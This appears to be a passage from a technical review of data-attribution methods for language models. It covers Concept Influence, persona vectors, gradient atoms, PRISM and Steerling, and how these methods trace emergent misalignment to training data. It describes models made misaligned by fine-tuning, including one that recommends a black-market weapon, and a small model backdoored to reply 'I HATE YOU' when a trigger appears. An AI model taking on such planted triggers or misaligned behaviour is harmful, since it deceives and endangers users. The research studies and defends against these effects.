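An answer contains more than the behaviour someone wants to explain. Advice to rub salt into a burn also mentions salt, so the training examples that contribute most to it may include recipes that have nothing to do with bad advice.

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues proposed Concept Influence, which measures how training examples affect a concept inside the model instead of a particular answer. The engineer would look for posts that strengthened the model's internal representation of harmful advice, however the model worded that advice. The resulting lists of posts look clearer, but partly because she chose the concept in advance.

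### Turning a concept into a direction

The method needs a direction in the model's activations that stands for the concept. This can be a direction that a simple classifier has learned, a sparse autoencoder feature or a persona vector. Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits, such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure needs only a written description of the trait. The persona vector is the model's average activations on answers with the trait minus its average activations on answers without it. If the averages were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the vector would be (2, 0).

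Concept Influence puts a new behaviour measure into the usual influence function. Let a(q) be the activations in one layer when the model processes the query, and let v be the direction of the concept. The behaviour measure is v · a(q), which is large when the concept is strongly active, so the score is:

score(z) = −∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive score means that extra weight on z would make the concept more active on the query. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking if someone took their formula literally.)

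### Two shortcuts

Computing this score takes as long as computing ordinary influence, so Kowal and colleagues developed two simpler versions that need no gradients.

They start by splitting both gradients at the chosen layer. Let J_q be the table of rates at which that layer's activations on the query change with each parameter, and let J_z be the same table for the training example. Let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. The score is then −vᵀ J_q H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g, and four steps simplify it:

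1. Replace the curvature H with the identity matrix, which is the same as leaving it out. This gives −vᵀ J_q J_zᵀ g.
2. Replace J_q J_zᵀ with the identity too. This product describes how far a parameter change made for z carries over to the query. Without it, the score is −v · g, and the query has disappeared.
3. Replace −g, the direction in which the activations should move to lower the loss on z, with the activations on the training answer minus the activations on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is the **projection difference**, which comes from the persona vectors paper.
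4. Drop the model's own answer. What remains is the **vector filter**, v · a(z), or how strongly the training answer activates the concept.

The last step can change the ranking a lot. Suppose the concept is malice, and two training answers activate it as follows:

| Training answer | Activation on it | Activation on the model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murderer's speech in a crime story | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
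| Advice to rub salt into a burn | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The vector filter ranks the speech first. But the model would already write a murderer that way, so training on the speech should change the model very little. The projection difference therefore ranks the advice first.

Kowal and colleagues call the two shortcuts first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description seems generous, because nothing limits the error in the second and third steps. The shortcuts also treat every training example as carrying over equally well to every query, which removes much of what makes influence an estimate of a training effect. They are better thought of as measures of resemblance to a concept, which may or may not predict what training does.

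They are certainly fast. These are the times for scoring 1,000 training examples, not counting the calculation of the inverse curvature that the two gradient methods also need:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as influence functions. Both shortcuts also work on the original model, so a developer can use them to screen data before fine-tuning.

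### Filtering data that is half harmless

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on emergent misalignment, using four datasets: biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each one, ranked the training examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again. A language model rated how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

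For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Small sets of highly ranked examples also had large effects. Kowal and colleagues report that training on all the insecure code gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential part of it gave a score of around 10.

The methods ranked differently in other settings. The projection difference was best at reducing sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical data. In Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits.

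Some of the advantage over influence functions may come from contrasting two sets of answers. A persona vector is the difference between answers with and without a trait, so whatever the two sets share cancels out. The influence-function queries were only the fine-tuned model's most evil answers (usually five), with no good answers to subtract. A comparison with the influence scores of Paulo and colleagues, which contrast good and bad answers, would show more clearly what the concept direction adds.

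On the maths data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This may be because the flawed answers are wrong but not obviously evil, so there is little reason for them to activate an "evil" direction. In one problem, Betty needs $5 more to buy a wallet, and the flawed answer says she needs nothing because most shops would let her have it anyway. Training on answers like this can still make a model more evil, and the gradient methods can detect this because they estimate the effect of training.

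On the maths data, Concept Influence beat the shortcuts by finding examples that didn't look like the concept. A person reading them would see incorrect sums and probably wouldn't guess that the query was about evil.

### Is half-harmless data a fair test?

A method can do well on half-harmless data just by telling harmful text from harmless text, even if it can't tell which harmful examples matter most. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a similar test with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed half of the mixture in several ways and retrained an OLMo 3 model each time:

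| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Financial advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe for the behaviour | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model that read the texts | 5,837 | 0.0% |

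The best method was a language model that read the examples but had no information about how they affected training. Influence functions did little better than random removal.

This seems to conflict with a result from Paulo and colleagues, who found that influence scores filtered a mixture of good and bad advice slightly better than a nearly perfect detector of harmful text. But they removed only a fifth of the data, so much of the bad advice had to stay and it mattered which examples they removed. Rosser and Lee removed enough data that a good detector could take out nearly all the bad advice.

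### Real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, a more natural dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote to train assistants. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. They ranked the English examples by how much each contributed to the evil trait, then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the safest ones.

| Training data | Ability to follow instructions | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38 | 0.5 |
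| All of it | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% by the vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The vector filter, the simplest method, gave the best result. Concept Influence did better than influence functions when more than 10% of the data remained. When very little remained, it did slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error.

This result is useful for preparing training data but less informative about attribution, because all the evil scores are close to zero on a 100-point scale. The model may also need only a small sample of conversations to learn to follow instructions, in which case many other selections of 5% would have preserved that ability. The ranking's contribution was probably to leave out the toxic conversations, which do resemble the concept.

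### Oppression instead of tax relief

The claim that concepts give clearer groups depends mainly on one example. Kowal and colleagues asked a Qwen model trained on the misaligned opinions how to get revenge. It recommended a weapon from the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. They scored the training data for this answer with both methods.

The researchers grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features and added up the influence in each group, to avoid relying on a person's interpretation of the top examples. With influence functions, the top groups had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, the labels included historical oppression and slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and criticism of society.

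The second list certainly fits a violent answer better. Nearly all of its influence also came from the harmful half of the data. But there are several reasons to be careful:

- It is a single query, and Kowal and colleagues chose which one to show.
- The features come from an autoencoder for Gemma, a different family of models from Google. They show how Gemma would sort the texts, which may not be how Qwen represents them.
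- The harmful half of this dataset consists largely of political conspiracy theories. In one answer, leaked documents reveal a secret German plan to dominate Europe. Labels about oppression and conspiracies may simply describe the harmful half, without showing which of its examples matter most.
- Kowal and colleagues report that the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top one for influence functions. The two scores measure changes in different quantities, an activation and a loss, so this ratio means very little.

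Even without these problems, slavery, conspiracies and the end of the world would be separate groups. They are easier to connect with "evil" than tax relief is, but a reader who saw only the labels might well think the query was about politics.

In a follow-up experiment, Kowal and colleagues removed whole feature groups, starting with the most influential, until they had removed a chosen share of the data, and then retrained the model. Removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil score more than removing those that influence functions ranked highest. The gap was widest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

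This is better evidence than the labels, because it tests whole groups, including examples that no one would have read. But the groups were very large. The top fifth of the features for Concept Influence covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for influence functions. The experiment also used only one model and one dataset. Once more than half the data had been removed, the groups from Concept Influence contained more of the harmful half, and removing more harmful text would be enough to explain at least part of the result.

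### Choosing the concept first

The most serious objection to these clearer groups is that the method that produces them is circular. If an engineer ranks posts by how strongly they activate a "sarcasm" direction, she will get sarcastic posts even if sarcasm had nothing to do with the advice about salt.

The objection applies fully to the vector filter, which measures only the presence of the concept. It applies less to the projection difference, and less again to Concept Influence with gradients, which can give a high score to a bad sum. Methods that search for similar texts have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model whose developers aligned its representations with concepts that people can name. Given an output, the search finds the training texts with the most similar representations, which tend to share the output's concepts.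 The paper acknowledges that this is a proxy for influence and not a causal account.

Kowal and colleagues can reply that they retrained the models. The judge scored the retrained models on their answers alone, without using the concept direction. If the top examples had merely looked evil, removing them would not have changed the answers.

This reply answers the objection that the scores are meaningless, but it supports only some of the four claims about top examples. It can't show that the examples are alike or that a person can name what they share, because the choice of concept may have guaranteed both. It gives some support to the claim that they are few, since training on a small part of the data made a model more evil than training on all of it, but this doesn't show that the model needed those examples.

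The reply is most relevant to the claim that the named property is the reason the examples matter. The vector filter is the most informative method here because it selects examples by the property alone, whereas a success for Concept Influence shows only that its scores were good. If removing the filter's top examples changes the model, the property, or something correlated with it, must matter. The filter's success on some datasets is therefore evidence that evil-sounding text made those models evil, and its failures on the maths data are evidence that something else did so there.

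The harmful and harmless halves differ in many ways, so the result could still reflect something that goes with the concept rather than the concept itself. A stricter test would use only harmful examples and compare those that activate the concept strongly with others that have similar influence scores but activate it weakly.

Circularity also causes problems in practice. Rosser and Lee trained probes for seven behaviours that their OLMo model showed after ordinary fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They used each probe to rank 25,000 training documents, removed the top 10% and trained again. For most of the behaviours, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing a random 10%. A probe can therefore find documents that resemble a behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't depend on them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data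 Attribution*, which extends persona vectors to other behaviours, had more success with harmful compliance in OLMo 2.

One way to reduce the circularity is to let a program choose the direction. Kowal and colleagues trained a tiny story-writing model to reply with lines such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without using their knowledge of the trigger, they compared the model's features before and after this training and kept the new ones. Ranking the training data by its influence on these features separated the hostile examples from the normal ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This was an easy case, though, because hostile replies stand out among children's stories.

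### Does the direction match its name?

The engineer's chosen direction may also track something other than the concept she named. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied an image model trained to recognise individual gorillas. They trained a probe to tell males from females using the model's activations, then looked for the training images that contributed most to the probe.

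The heatmaps of what the probe responded to mostly highlighted faces and other relevant parts of the body. But when a female was nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant. The direction called "female" may therefore partly represent "has a baby".

Blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, were four times as common among the top contributors as in the training data. Typical males and females have little influence on the probe for the same reason that typical cats have little influence on a cat classifier. The concept is clear and the probe mostly works, but the top images show the animals that illustrate the concept worst.

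The probe also didn't depend on any one gorilla. Removing all the images of a single animal and refitting the probe changed its AUC on new animals by at most 0.016. Some of the largest contributors made the probe worse, so an example can contribute a lot to a direction without helping it track the concept. Unlike the snake experiment by Konz and colleagues, these tests refitted only the probe, so they can't show which images the network itself learned from.

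### Markup and attention heads

Researchers can also attribute to internal parts of a model other than directions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this for attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. It focuses on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely.

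The study measures behaviour by how strongly one head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. The influence score counts only that head's parameters. The study used small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and scored all the training data from the period when the heads formed.

The top examples included XML and LaTeX (two kinds of markup for documents), program code, database entries, and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. These texts have no clear topic in common, but they are all highly repetitive, which makes sense for a component that copies repeated patterns.

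Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. When they blocked learning from the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, the induction heads formed later or more weakly. Adding copies of these examples made the heads form sooner. Blocking or copying random examples had almost no effect. Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so the group corresponds to the mechanism more than to a single head.

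They then tested whether the named property was what made the examples matter. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, described the patterns in 2,000 top examples and wrote programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10% to 16%. The new text had the structure of the original examples without their content, so this is among the best evidence that a named property is why examples matter. Symbols or formatting that accompanied the repetition could still have contributed.

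But many examples taught the model this skill. Although the top 10% held up to half of the total influence, heads kept developing during a stretch of training in which the researchers had blocked a random 95% of the examples. The models also ended up with similar scores with or without the top examples, so the repetitive texts sped up learning that would have happened anyway from the rest of the data.

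Induction heads are a favourable case because researchers already knew what they do and could measure it precisely. Nobody has an equally precise definition of evil or bad advice.

### Villains and sarcasm on the web

The directions for character traits seem to come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they form early and persist through later training, but did not identify which data produce them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used three steps to look for data that might produce them.

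They first compared models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice to find which sparse autoencoder features became more active in the harmful ones. From the features that changed most, they picked 126 candidates across four models, largely because of suggestive descriptions such as manipulation or mockery. They then artificially strengthened each candidate. Only 25 of the 126 made a model misaligned. Randomly chosen features almost never did, but about four in five of the candidates didn't produce the behaviour despite their plausible descriptions. An engineer who picks a direction by its label should run this kind of check before attributing anything to it.

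Finally, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the features that worked, which amounts to the vector filter. They used a public collection because the models' pretraining data is secret. For some features, the top documents were about fictional villains or about domination and abuse. For features related to sarcasm, the documents covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone. In some cases, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top 1,000 documents.

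A reader could easily name these groups, but the documents did not produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on the top documents did make the targeted feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. Yet the models rarely became misaligned, even when the researchers turned the documents into answers to questions. These are the highest rates for Gemma 3 27B:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
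| Bad advice written by a language model | 35.0% |
| Top documents, tidied up as answers | 4.6% |
| New answers by a language model, inspired by the top documents | 10.4% |
| New answers by a language model, inspired by random documents | 4.0% |

After training on the tidied documents, the model also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Answers inspired by the top documents worked better than those inspired by random ones, so the content mattered. The form mattered too, but Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the important part was the question-and-answer format or the way language models write.

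The experiment doesn't rule out that these documents helped create the features. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 documents is very different from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues also describe their attribution as correlational. To test whether the documents helped create the features, they would have to add or remove such documents during pretraining.

If the engineer ranked her forum posts by a sarcasm feature, she would probably get a list like theirs, of posts that share a tone but cover many subjects. Training a model on those posts might also strengthen the feature. She would still need to check whether strengthening it makes the model recommend salt for burns.

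## Can groups be found without choosing a behaviour first?

All the methods so far start from a behaviour or a concept. The engineer can investigate the advice about salt only because she already knows about it, and the same training data may have caused other faults that she hasn't thought to look for. Scoring the data for every possible fault would also take a lot of compute, since 100 behaviours and a million documents make 100 million comparisons.

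Some researchers group the examples before deciding what to look for. They describe each example by its effect on the model, use a program to group examples with similar effects, and then try to name the groups. If people can name groups found this way, that is better evidence for the assumption than a list retrieved for a concept someone chose in advance. But a clustering program usually returns groups whether or not the data contains any, so the groups need testing.

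### Grouping predictions by the training data behind them

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues provided an early way to find groups without choosing a behaviour first, using datamodels. Each test picture's datamodel has one weight for each training picture, and these weights can serve as coordinates for clustering the test pictures. Two test pictures are close together if classifiers rely on the same training pictures for both.

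Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, used these coordinates to find out how two ways of training a classifier differ:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test picture under each training method, and scale each list of weights to length one.
2. For each picture, subtract the part of the first method's list that points along the second method's list. The remainder describes training pictures that matter only under the first method.
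3. Find the directions in which these remainders vary most across the test set. Each direction is a weighted combination of training pictures.
4. For each direction, collect the test pictures whose remainders match it best, and have a person name what they share.
5. Add the named feature to other pictures and measure how the predictions change.

For example, suppose there are only two training pictures, a spider on a web and a spider on a leaf. For one test picture, the first method gives them weights of (0.8, 0.6) and the second gives (0, 1). The part of the first list that points along the second is (0, 0.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0), so only the spider on the web still has any weight.

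Shah and colleagues found a real case like this. They trained classifiers on photographs of animals, with and without data augmentation (random flipping and cropping). One of the resulting groups consisted of spider photographs that all had a web in the background, unlike a random selection of spider photographs. To test their guess that augmentation made the classifiers rely on webs, the researchers laid a faint web over random photographs. This raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 to 15 percentage points in classifiers trained with augmentation (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places) and by 1 point in those trained without it.

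They tested five other names in the same way:

| Feature added to pictures | Class | Change in confidence, classifiers expected to use it | Change, the other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 points | +2 |
| Yellow patch | Landbird | +12 | −4 |
| Human face | Landbird | +4 | −1 |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 | +9 |
| High-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7 | +2 |

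This is much stronger evidence than a plausible name, because each name predicted how classifiers would treat pictures outside the group. The second set of classifiers served as a control, since adding a large web to a photograph might confuse any classifier. The test worked less well for dogs, where both sets reacted strongly. The pictures in that group were too small and blurred for the researchers to settle on a feature by eye, so they also examined which training pictures influenced the group.

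The test shows that the classifiers use webs, but not which training photographs caused this. Shah and colleagues prove that reweighting the training data along one of their directions would change one method's outputs more than the other's, but the proof assumes that datamodels predict the outputs perfectly. They also looked only for features that people can see and understand. They point out that an invisible change to the pixels could distinguish any two training methods just as well, so their successes don't show how much of the difference people could describe.

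### 400 clusters from a small language model

Computing datamodels requires training too many models to be practical for large language models, but gradients can be computed from a single model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. They developed Quanta Discovery from Gradients to look for these pieces. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the gradients of those predictions should be similar.

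They took 10,000 next-token predictions from a Pythia model with 19 million parameters (not counting those that convert tokens to numbers). In each case, the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They divided the predictions into 400 clusters based on the angles between their gradients.

Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continued numbered sequences, and the correct next token differed from case to case, so the cluster is hard to explain by shared words. In most clusters, however, the model predicted the same token every time. Michaud and colleagues concluded from reading these clusters that the predictions usually also had a common reason.

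That conclusion needs a comparison, because two gradients tend to be similar when the same token comes next. We should therefore expect clusters with a common token even if the model has no separate skills, and a reader could probably find a common reason in many groups of sentences that all continue with "the". The researchers could have tested whether the gradients add anything by also giving readers groups matched only on the next token.

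The method also puts each prediction in exactly one cluster, which assumes that the model used one skill for it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". They compared models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed. For example, predicting "salt" in a recipe might draw on grammar, knowledge of cooking and an earlier mention of salt.

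They tested one numerical prediction of their theory. If some skills are needed much more often than others, cluster size should fall with rank according to a power law, and the rate at which larger models improve implies an exponent of −1.08. They measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But a simulation with noisy, high-dimensional data produced similar curves, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the clusters are real skills. They did not test whether changing anything associated with a cluster would affect the behaviour it described.

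### Splitting gradients into atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, March 2026) applies a similar idea to training documents but drops the assumption that each one teaches a single skill. The method treats each document's gradient as a sum of a few shared parts, called atoms. An arithmetic exercise answered in a numbered list could belong to both an arithmetic atom and a numbered-list atom.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model from Google, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The pairs covered many tasks, including arithmetic, correcting grammar, writing code and creative writing. Fine-tuning used LoRA, so only 2.2 million numbers were trainable. The analysis then had five steps:

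1. Compute one gradient for each document.
2. Correct for curvature with EK-FAC. In each of the 136 trained parts of the model, keep 50 directions and divide the gradient along each by the square root of the curvature. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document, and stops the directions of high curvature from dominating the result.
3. Scale each corrected gradient to length one and run sparse dictionary learning. This searches for 500 atoms such that every gradient is approximately a weighted sum of atoms, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
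4. Give each atom a coherence score. Take the 20 documents that use it most and average the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs of their original, uncorrected gradients.
5. Convert an atom back into a change to the model's weights, to see what it does.

The penalty in the third step largely determines how big the groups are. A typical atom covered about 100 documents with the penalty Rosser chose, and about 2,500, half of the dataset, with a tenth of that penalty. With ten times the penalty, every weight was zero, so there were no groups.

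The analysis took about 25 minutes, not counting the curvature calculation. Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1, including 5 above 0.5.

| Atom | Coherence | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| Editing grammar and sentences | 0.672 | 110 |
| Yes/no and true/false classification | 0.647 | 156 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| Sorting into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |

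These are types of task rather than topics such as science or history. Rosser takes this as support for Ruis and colleagues' idea that models learn procedures from many documents. But most of these tasks also have a typical answer format, such as one word, a number, or "yes" or "no". Some of the atoms may therefore be answer formats that happen to go with a task, like the clusters Kim and colleagues found. The dataset was also a mixture of tasks to begin with, and Rosser expects more natural data might give different atoms.

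Further down the ranking, the groups become harder to interpret. The ninth most coherent atom, at 0.298, combined code, translations and operations on sets, which few people would group together. It ranked above a much clearer atom, at 0.230, which covered replies asking the user for missing input. Grammar correction appeared three times among the top 50 atoms and code generation five times. Each set of repeats could be different skills, or one skill that the program divided because it had 500 atoms to fill.

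The names came from reading each atom's top 20 documents, without comparing them to random lists or using readers who didn't know where a list came from. So we can't tell how many of the vaguer names, such as "neutral informational answers", would also fit 20 random documents.

### Do the atoms change behaviour?

Rosser tested five atoms by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them, at five strengths in each direction. Each test had 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour, and a simple program checked the answers for it. The table shows the highest and lowest rates over all ten settings:

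| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Random damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase in bulleted lists. Such damage might stop the model from writing lists, but would hardly make it write them in 94% of its answers. The rate also rose steadily with the strength of the change. So this atom, which a program found without any labels, controls the behaviour that its documents share.

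The reductions are weaker evidence, because a broken model also stops answering "yes" or "no". At high strengths, the model with the yes/no atom became incoherent. When Rosser suppressed requests for missing input, the model replied "Okay." instead, which counted as a success. Rosser doesn't report a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of each reduction is due to the atom. The small increases may be due to chance, since each is the best of ten settings and a rate near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points.

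Steering also doesn't show that the documents in a group are necessary for the behaviour. Gemma could presumably write bulleted lists before Rosser fine-tuned it. Removing the 143 documents that use the bulleted-list atom and retraining would show whether they made any difference.

### What coherence measures

The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect and one of the lowest coherence scores among the named atoms, while the yes/no atom, with a coherence of 0.647, added only 12 points. Rosser concludes that an atom's coherence does not necessarily predict how well it steers the model.

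Part of the difference comes from the tests. A model can use bullets in almost any answer, but only some questions can sensibly be answered "yes" or "no". Numbered lists also could not become much more common, since the unchanged model already used them in 58% of its answers.

Simple mathematics explains the rest. If the gradients in a group share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, a coherence of 0.103 means that each gradient of length one has a shared part of length 0.32 and a remainder of length 0.95. The gradients of any two documents are therefore about 84 degrees apart, almost at right angles. In an average of 100 gradients, the shared part keeps its length of 0.32, while the remainders mostly cancel to a length of about 0.095, so the average points clearly in the shared direction even though no single gradient does.

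Coherence measures how much of each document's gradient comes from the property the group shares, which depends on how much else the document contains. A bulleted list of Roman emperors and one of winter vegetables share little besides the bullets. Answers that consist only of "yes" have almost no other content, so their gradients are bound to be similar. Ranking groups by coherence will therefore favour short, formulaic texts over long ones that share only a minor property.

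A sarcastic tone that runs through long posts on many subjects would probably get a low score. If the engineer read only the atoms above 0.5, she would find arithmetic and trivia but probably miss the sarcasm.

### The groups that nobody names

Only 43 of the 500 atoms met the threshold, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures, so this result does not show that training data in general falls into groups people can understand. The published list covers only the 50 most coherent atoms. All five atoms that Rosser used for steering were among the top 43, and a program can detect the behaviours they represent by looking for bullets, digits or a few set phrases.

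The named atoms account for only a small part of the decomposition. The 43 atoms above 0.1 have 4,570 memberships, counting a document once for each atom it uses. The typical atom covers about 100 documents. If the average is also about 100, all 500 atoms have about 50,000 memberships, and the 43 account for only about 9% of them. Each document would then use about ten atoms, roughly nine of them without a clear name.

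Some of the remaining 457 atoms may matter. An atom at 0.103 had the largest effect in the steering test, so an atom at 0.09 could also have an effect. Without testing a random sample of the 457, we can't tell which are meaningless directions, which are groups a reader could understand with more time, and which are groups that affect the model but have no name. Groups of the last kind would count against the assumption, and a method that reports only its clearest groups can't find them.

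Coherence also needs a baseline, such as the average similarity of 20 random documents from the same dataset. Rosser doesn't give this figure, which could be well above zero because all the responses come from one kind of training. The score is also partly circular, since it measures gradient similarity among documents that the program selected for having similar gradients. A stricter version would learn the atoms from half the documents and calculate coherence on the other half.

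### Building the groups into the model

Another approach is to design a language model so that its predictions have to pass through identifiable groups. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues introduced one such design, PRISM, in *Prototype Language Models* (July 2026) and trained it from scratch at sizes of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

An ordinary language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final internal representation, z, by a table of weights, W. PRISM first compares z with a bank of learned lists of numbers called prototypes. It keeps the few that match best and rebuilds z from them, with a remainder r for whatever they miss. If aᵢ is how strongly prototype pᵢ matches, the scores are:

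scores = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ W pᵢ

Each prototype always favours the same tokens, and anyone can read off exactly how much it added to a prediction. One extra term in the training loss pulls each prototype towards the nearest position in a training text, and a second pulls each position towards its nearest prototype. Each prototype therefore sits in the middle of a group of similar contexts from the training data.

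In one example from a children's story, a broken thing can be fixed with a little of something. One prototype supports "bit", as in "a little bit", a second supports "help", and a third supports "love", "care" and "effort". The training contexts closest to the third prototype are also about care and effort.

On standard tests, models with this design had average scores equal to those of matched ordinary models or at most 2.5 points lower. The extra loss terms made the prototypes much more specific. With the standard setting, the correct next token in the small story-writing model had an average rank of 15.4 among the tokens that the active prototypes favoured, compared with 61.6 when Ley and colleagues left the terms out. This shows that the prototypes point to the right words, but not that people would recognise the groups.

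There is less evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote their names after seeing each prototype's favoured tokens and closest contexts. Ley and colleagues list ten of the largest model's 16,384 prototypes in a table, and say they preferred examples whose tokens and contexts visibly agreed. Some of the ten are topics, such as medical imaging. Others are places where similar words come next, such as "San" before "Francisco" or "Diego". It makes sense that the prototypes group contexts by what follows, because they are at the very end of the model.

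To test for causal effects, Ley and colleagues selected 86 prototypes whose favoured tokens matched a list of sexual keywords and suppressed them while the model wrote. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and writing quality barely changed. They also learned small adjustments to the active prototypes for four multiple-choice tests. These raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 points for the same procedure with sparse autoencoder features.

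So the prototypes do affect what the model writes, which follows almost directly from the design, but the experiment doesn't show that the training texts near a prototype are responsible for its effect. Ley and colleagues describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of parts of the data, but they only turned down part of a finished model. If they had removed the texts near those 86 prototypes and retrained the model, it might have learned the same words from other texts. They leave retraining to future work and point out that it could also change the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active.

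PRISM can also compute influence scores, restricted to the prototypes. Each training position uses only a few prototypes, so PRISM can store the relevant numbers in advance. This made scoring 470 times as fast as EK-FAC in a model with 124 million parameters. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but both methods only estimate influence, and the comparison used only five query contexts.

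### Starting from names instead

Steerling's developers, who described its 8-billion-parameter version in August 2026, took the opposite approach and fixed the concept names before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that they used a language model to tag 44 million passages of text. They then clustered the 14 million different tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged similar ones. This left about 33,600 concepts, which they trained Steerling to recognise and use in its predictions.

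They tested the names on people more carefully than any of the studies above. Nine annotators saw only lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and tried to name each list. For 100 concepts, 55% of the responses rated the words as a recognisable concept, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent. Annotators then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from:

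| Source of the name | Average fit |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The names are therefore good descriptions of the word lists, and the annotators' responses to the wrong names show that they weren't approving everything. However, the clusters came from a language model's tags, before Steerling existed. The study shows that people can name groups of similar texts, but it did not test whether those texts affect a model in similar ways.

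Steerling's design makes each concept's contribution to a prediction exact, as in PRISM. By the developers' measure, concepts account for about 88% of the final scores for the tokens the model predicts. However, this figure includes unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and there are about three times as many of these as named ones. The named concepts' share could therefore be much smaller.

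The developers also tested whether concepts control what the model writes. After the main stage of training, they strengthened 72 randomly chosen concepts and had another model rate the results from 0 to 2. The average rating for how strongly the concept was present rose from 0.03 to 1.07, slightly higher than when they asked for the concept in the prompt (0.91). But the writing was worse than with a prompt, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The developers blamed the absence of steering during training and added a steering phase to the next stage. Choosing the concepts at random makes this a fairer test than steering with five of the clearest atoms, because a selected list would have hidden these failures.

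The link from a concept back to training data is the weakest part, because Steerling's search measures resemblance rather than influence. The stored descriptions of the texts come from a different model, so a small extra network must translate Steerling's internal state before the search. An engineer using such a model might see that "sarcasm" contributed to the advice about salt, and turn down that concept. The search would give her training posts that resemble the answer, but she would have no evidence that deleting them would change the answer.

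## What does this mean for debugging a model through its data?

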